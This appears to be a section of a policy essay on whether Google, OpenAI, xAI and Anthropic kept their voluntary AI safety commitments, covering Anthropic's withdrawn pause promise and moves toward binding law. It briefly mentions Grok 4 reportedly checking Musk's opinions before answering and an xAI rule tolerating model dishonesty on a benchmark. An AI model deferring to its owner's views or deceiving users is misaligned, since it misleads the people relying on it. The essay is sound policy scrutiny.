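The same participant thought the letter was too lenient on Google, because much of the reason for having UK AISI disappears if it cannot examine models before release. That is a serious objection to what Google did, but it is less clear that Google breached its commitment, since under the Seoul text, companies are to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The participant also guessed that no other outsider had seen the model before release, which is possible but cannot be determined from Google's statement.

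The doubter then conceded that Google had, on balance, not fully complied, and added that perhaps they themselves just didn't care much about these particular commitments. This view has some merit, since Google's eventual results were mostly reassuring and nobody has pointed to harm that an earlier report would have prevented. Hashim would presumably reply that only Google knew the results were reassuring until the report came out, and that the public would have waited just as long for bad results.

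### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google's first model card appeared, and said it would not publish a safety report for the model. A spokesperson said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) that there would be no separate system card because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". When CyberScoop asked about its policy, OpenAI pointed to its 2023 text, which limits the promises to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier".

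This is a better defence than Google's. The July 2023 commitments do contain that limit, and GPT-4.1 was well behind the best models in general reasoning. Google's own model card shows GPT-4.1 scoring 5.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 18.8% for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 20.3% for o3, which OpenAI released the same week as GPT-4.1. The defence fails only if "current" means the frontier as of July 2023, which GPT-4.1 had clearly passed.

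Even a reasonable reading of the clause can lead to a bad result. GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks, though below the level that would have stopped its release. Kahn and Nolan observed that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. The newer model improved most in programming, a skill relevant to cyberattacks. In OpenAI's tests, it beat GPT-4o by 21.4 points on a benchmark of software engineering tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*.

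That same week OpenAI promised to go on publishing its findings on severe risks "with each frontier model release". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists Deep Research as a past example, though by Hashim's dating its report came 23 days late. OpenAI evidently counted from the wider release in February. The two cases show how much a company gains by deciding for itself what counts as "frontier" and "release".

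### Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025. Transformer's weekly issue *What the EU code of practice actually requires* noted in one sentence that xAI did not appear to have released any safety information. The issue also included a report that the model looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions.

The case deserved more attention, because xAI had fewer excuses than Google or OpenAI. It never signed the White House commitments, but in Seoul it did promise to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limits. Grok 4 was plainly a frontier model, scoring twice as high as Claude 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. xAI did not argue that no report was due, and it did not reply when Fortune asked whether one existed (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

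Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no testing, saying it had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Outsiders were in the same position as Hashim had been with Google in March, except that an adviser had now said xAI had run some tests.

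Later that year xAI published its first model card and a safety framework. Critics were largely unimpressed by both. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* singled out the framework's rule for misalignment, which allows xAI to release a model if it is dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on a benchmark called MASK. The article argued that this test has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. By April 2026 xAI's reports covered more topics. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses malicious use, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

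### Google's later releases

Google has since published model cards much faster. Its list of model cards gives the date of each card's latest update. For Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, that date is the day the model launched (18 November and 17 December 2025), so both cards must have been public by then. The list doesn't show when cards that Google later revised first appeared, such as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is dated 27 June 2025.

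Two of these launches would have fallen under the old exceptions, but Google published model cards for both. It released Gemini 3 Pro to developers as a "preview", and it opened Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to subscribers on its most expensive plan on 1 August 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated the same day, whereas OpenAI had argued in February that a release to such a small group of customers did not yet call for a report. The date does not show how much a card contains, though, and the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the results people most want.

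Hashim complained early about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but he can't take sole credit for the change. Fortune and TechCrunch were questioning Google within days of his article, and Bankston, Wildeford, Woodside and PauseAI kept up the pressure during Transformer's break or afterwards. The Deep Think card appeared four weeks before the lawmakers' letter, so the letter can't explain it. Google has not said why its practice changed, and it may have finished its safety reports sooner once it had a routine.

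## Withdrawn promises and the case for law

In most of the disputes so far, the company insisted that it had kept its word. Anthropic, however, openly withdrew a promise in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dropped a commitment to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell short. Hashim interviewed the executive responsible for the policy and concluded that voluntary commitments do not work.

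### The old rule and the new one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required safeguards for models that reached certain capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that reached it needed a set of safeguards called ASL-3, against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic couldn't put these in place immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it couldn't do that either, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security met the ASL-3 standard.

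A footnote said that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. It would acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that even the 2023 version had an exception, though a much narrower one, for an "extreme emergency". The pause was therefore always conditional, but many people thought it was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

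Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. Version 2.2 required security good enough to stop a state from stealing the weights of a model that dramatically sped up AI progress, but version 3.0 only recommends it. Version 3.0 also adds a requirement to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks and covers some models it uses only internally. Anthropic must also now publish a list of safety goals, which it does not treat as firm commitments.

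In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations. The main one is when it leads its rivals, meaning that it has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker than theirs.

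Hashim told readers that Anthropic would hold itself to its original commitments if it had a substantial lead. The exception in version 3.4 is narrower. It requires "highly capable" AI, which means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically accelerating AI progress. A model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon but met neither condition would not trigger the exception. The duty also ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if its model is no safer than before.

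None of the four revisions since February has restored the old commitment to pause. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, and version 3.4 adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Any company is free to pause, so this gives outsiders nothing to hold Anthropic to. A more useful change later in April allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request an external review of a Risk Report.

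### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief scientist, is also its responsible scaling officer. In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, he told Hashim that the company had hoped its promises would lead to "some kind of international treaty or legislation", which had not happened. He also argued that stopping alone would achieve little because other companies would carry on, and that Anthropic would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. "I don't think we'd have any real credibility to talk about risks at all," he said.

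Anthropic (2026) gave a further reason in its announcement. It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but it is hard to persuade them with uncertain evidence.

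Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also co-founded Open Philanthropy, Transformer's main funder. He argued that the old rule pressured staff to understate what models could do. If staff had decided that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic might have had to stop work for years, which he thought would have brought the public little benefit. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements so far, but he had felt the pressure. He also thought people work harder towards goals they can reach, and compared the company to a runner who gets a better time by aiming for a personal record rather than a world record.

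Karnofsky's point about pressure is the most serious of these reasons, because a safety framework does little good if the company misjudges its own models. But the new policy reduces the pressure without removing it, because Anthropic still decides whether a model is "highly capable", and that decision can still require it to delay.

### Hashim's answer

Hashim accepted much of this. "On its own terms, the logic makes sense," he wrote, because if OpenAI is willing to release something dangerous, Anthropic does not make matters much worse by releasing its own version. In the same article, he praised Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. But he was troubled by the loss of the principle that developers should not build what they cannot confidently make safe. He called what remained "an admission that voluntary commitments simply won't work".

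He also accused Anthropic of "playing word games" by writing that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone, when "will not" would be more accurate. He is right about pausing, since nothing prevents a company from stopping its own training. Anthropic has a better case on security. It cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, found that keeping out the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". But when a company can't build a safeguard it needs, the obvious response is to pause, and Anthropic could still have done so.

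Hashim's broader conclusion goes further than this case supports. Anthropic credits the RSP with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous requests about biology and chemistry, and it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. That took considerable effort, and Williams and Freund note that the new policy lowers none of the safeguards already in place. The promise to pause would have been much harder to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it before it was tested. The evidence suggests that a company may keep a voluntary promise while the burden is bearable, but is likely to drop it when keeping it would mean falling behind. That is still a serious weakness, because the pause mattered most for the most dangerous models.

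The revised policy lets Anthropic continue because others have, which is also hard to reconcile with its promise in Seoul to stop if it could not keep a model's risks below its threshold. Version 2.2 of the RSP listed the Seoul commitments among those it helped to satisfy. Anthropic did follow the Seoul procedure for revising a framework, by announcing the change and giving its reasons at length.

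OpenAI, like Anthropic, made its precautions depend on competitors. In April 2025, it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It said it would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

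This clause is closer to Anthropic's old footnote than to its new policy. OpenAI starts from strict requirements and may relax them if a rival behaves badly, whereas Anthropic now starts from more modest ones and will tighten them if its rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead. Google DeepMind had added its own condition about rivals two months before OpenAI did. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their commitments, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already allowed themselves to do so.

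### From broken promises to law

Hashim had already called for regulation in March 2025, citing Google's missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's change gave him a better argument. More scrutiny might be enough to make a company publish a late report, and Google did become faster at publishing. But scrutiny would do much less about Anthropic's problem, which is that a careful company loses ground to its rivals unless they have to follow the same rule.

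Anthropic agrees with much of this. Version 3.4 of its RSP describes third-party oversight of all the leading developers as probably the best way to carry out its recommendations. Hashim and Anthropic disagree about how soon to demand binding rules, and they did so before the policy changed. In Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, published in January 2026, Hashim criticised an essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wanted governments to start with transparency laws, which would produce the evidence for stricter rules later. He warned that "overly prescriptive legislation" could turn into "safety theater".

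Hashim thought this sensible in principle but too slow given Amodei's own forecast that "powerful AI" was one or two years away. California took almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass its transparency law, SB 53, so Hashim doubted that legislators would bring in tougher rules within a year. He wanted Anthropic to push harder for them, and Williams and Freund later made the same criticism. If the company believes the problem is one of collective action, its own reasoning implies that stronger regulation is needed.

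By June, Anthropic was arguing that governments and companies should be able to slow work on the most advanced AI, or halt it for a time, if they needed to. Still, the companies have been more willing to accept outside testing than to give outsiders the power to stop them. In June, OpenAI published a plan for mandatory government evaluations of the most capable models, but it did not want the evaluators to be able to "approve or block deployments".

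Hashim's own proposals are fairly modest. In *A deal not worth making*, he suggested a federal law on transparency, a firm legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the US government's AI testing body) and perhaps a testing regime. In return, Congress would stop the states from making their own rules, but only on those issues.

He was more enthusiastic about a draft bill by two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which he reviewed in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. It would require leading developers to hire licensed outside auditors, who would check whether a company followed its own safety framework and whether its precautions were adequate. The draft did not force companies to do what the auditors recommended, but an aide to Trahan told Hashim that the final bill would. In exchange, the bill would impose a three-year ban on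 state laws about the development of AI models, which Hashim feared could block some child-safety laws. He didn't expect the bill to get far, mainly because of opposition from House Democrats and scepticism among Republican leaders.

### A framework that outsiders could not read

While Congress debated, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up a voluntary system in which the government would test frontier models before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others in early August to clear up confusion about the rules. The administration did not publish the resulting framework, and only a few companies had seen it.

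In Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, Hashim objected to the leaked details of the framework. Key terms reportedly had no clear definition. Models with openly downloadable weights were exempt, though he thought they might pose the greatest risks. The reported rules on internal use seemed backwards to him. The government encouraged companies to wait until a model was almost ready for release before sharing it, and once they shared it, their employees could no longer use it. A company might therefore have its staff use an earlier, less safe version.

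But his main complaint was secrecy. Outside experts could not suggest improvements to the framework or check whether anyone was following it, and he wrote that "in a democracy, the rules are public". He could compare Google's promises with its failure to publish a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro because those promises were public. No reporter could do the same with an unpublished framework, even if companies followed it more faithfully than they had followed the White House commitments.

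People who otherwise disagree about regulation shared this objection. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there might be good reason to classify the benchmark used in testing, but saw none for hiding how the programme worked. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants tighter rules, called the secrecy a "dangerous mistake". Hashim thought publication would help but not be enough, because secrecy would remain the default as long as the White House held the power. In the long term, he wanted Congress to legislate. He had complained in *Government control of AI has begun* that slow legislators had left important decisions to officials' discretion.

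### Replies to the argument for law

Companies can write a voluntary policy faster than legislators can pass a law, and can correct it more easily. Anthropic argued in July 2025, as Transformer reported, that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. The RSP is good evidence for this. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026 and twice reworded its threshold for automated AI research, which it found difficult to define. Legislators could not have amended a statute that quickly. But Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause just as easily. A law can require companies to undergo audits and leave the choice of tests to auditors, which is roughly how the Obernolte and Trahan draft would work.

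Voluntary promises can also serve as drafts for law, and to some extent they have. Safety frameworks of the kind Anthropic introduced in 2023 influenced legislation, and California, New York and the EU now require leading developers to publish them. Hashim complained that the pause commitments in these frameworks were supposed to build political support for binding rules but had failed to, and he is right about that.

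Karnofsky has observed that legislators are much more willing to require what companies already do. If so, Anthropic may have made a legal duty to pause less likely by withdrawing its own promise to pause. Hashim hoped the withdrawal would instead strengthen the case for law by exposing the weakness of such promises. The June draft bill went some way towards what he wanted, but there is no sign that Anthropic's change prompted it.

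Williams and Freund offer a different defence, that a company does better to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't follow. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. It could have invoked its old exception instead, but this would have given it a reason to understate how much its own models added to the danger. They disliked the new policy at first and became more positive as they studied it, mainly because of the Risk Reports and the published goals.

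The new policy gives readers a more accurate idea of what Anthropic will do, but less to hold the company to. Williams and Freund accept that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable danger would not cause the same alarm as a pause. Most of the new documents also rely on Anthropic's account of itself. A company's honesty about what it won't do alone is no argument against requiring every company to do it. Karnofsky agrees that governments can't leave safety to the companies.

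### What is law and what is still voluntary

| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, reports on new models, reports of serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law | Published safety frameworks |
| EU AI Act | Law, with enforcement since August 2026 | Severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models, among much else |
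| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Safety frameworks, risk assessments before release, reports of serious incidents |
| White House testing framework | Voluntary and unpublished | Government tests before release |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Internal controls, audits, board oversight |

SB 53 resolves some of the ambiguities that Google and OpenAI exploited in 2025. A developer must publish its report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. Large developers must also follow their own safety frameworks, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the companies write those frameworks, and can change them as long as they publish the new version and a justification. California can therefore punish a company that ignores its framework, but not one that openly weakens it, as Anthropic did. The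 RSP also goes beyond what the law requires, and Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate document, so most of its promises in the RSP are still voluntary.

The EU code has a similar gap. Companies that follow it must assess a model's risks before deployment, and must bring in external evaluators if the model may be more dangerous than those already on the market. When the final draft appeared in July 2025, the Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, complained that companies could still decide for themselves which levels of risk were unacceptable. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, another policy group, told Transformer that the public would see only summaries of redacted frameworks. American and European rules therefore still lack much of what Hashim wants from law, including outside judgement of whether a company's precautions are good enough.

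The newest promises are also voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) adds that some audits are to be external and that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding.

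External audits could give outsiders a better check than the 2023 commitments did, depending on what the auditors are allowed to examine and publish. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, and all but xAI had signed the White House commitments under Biden.
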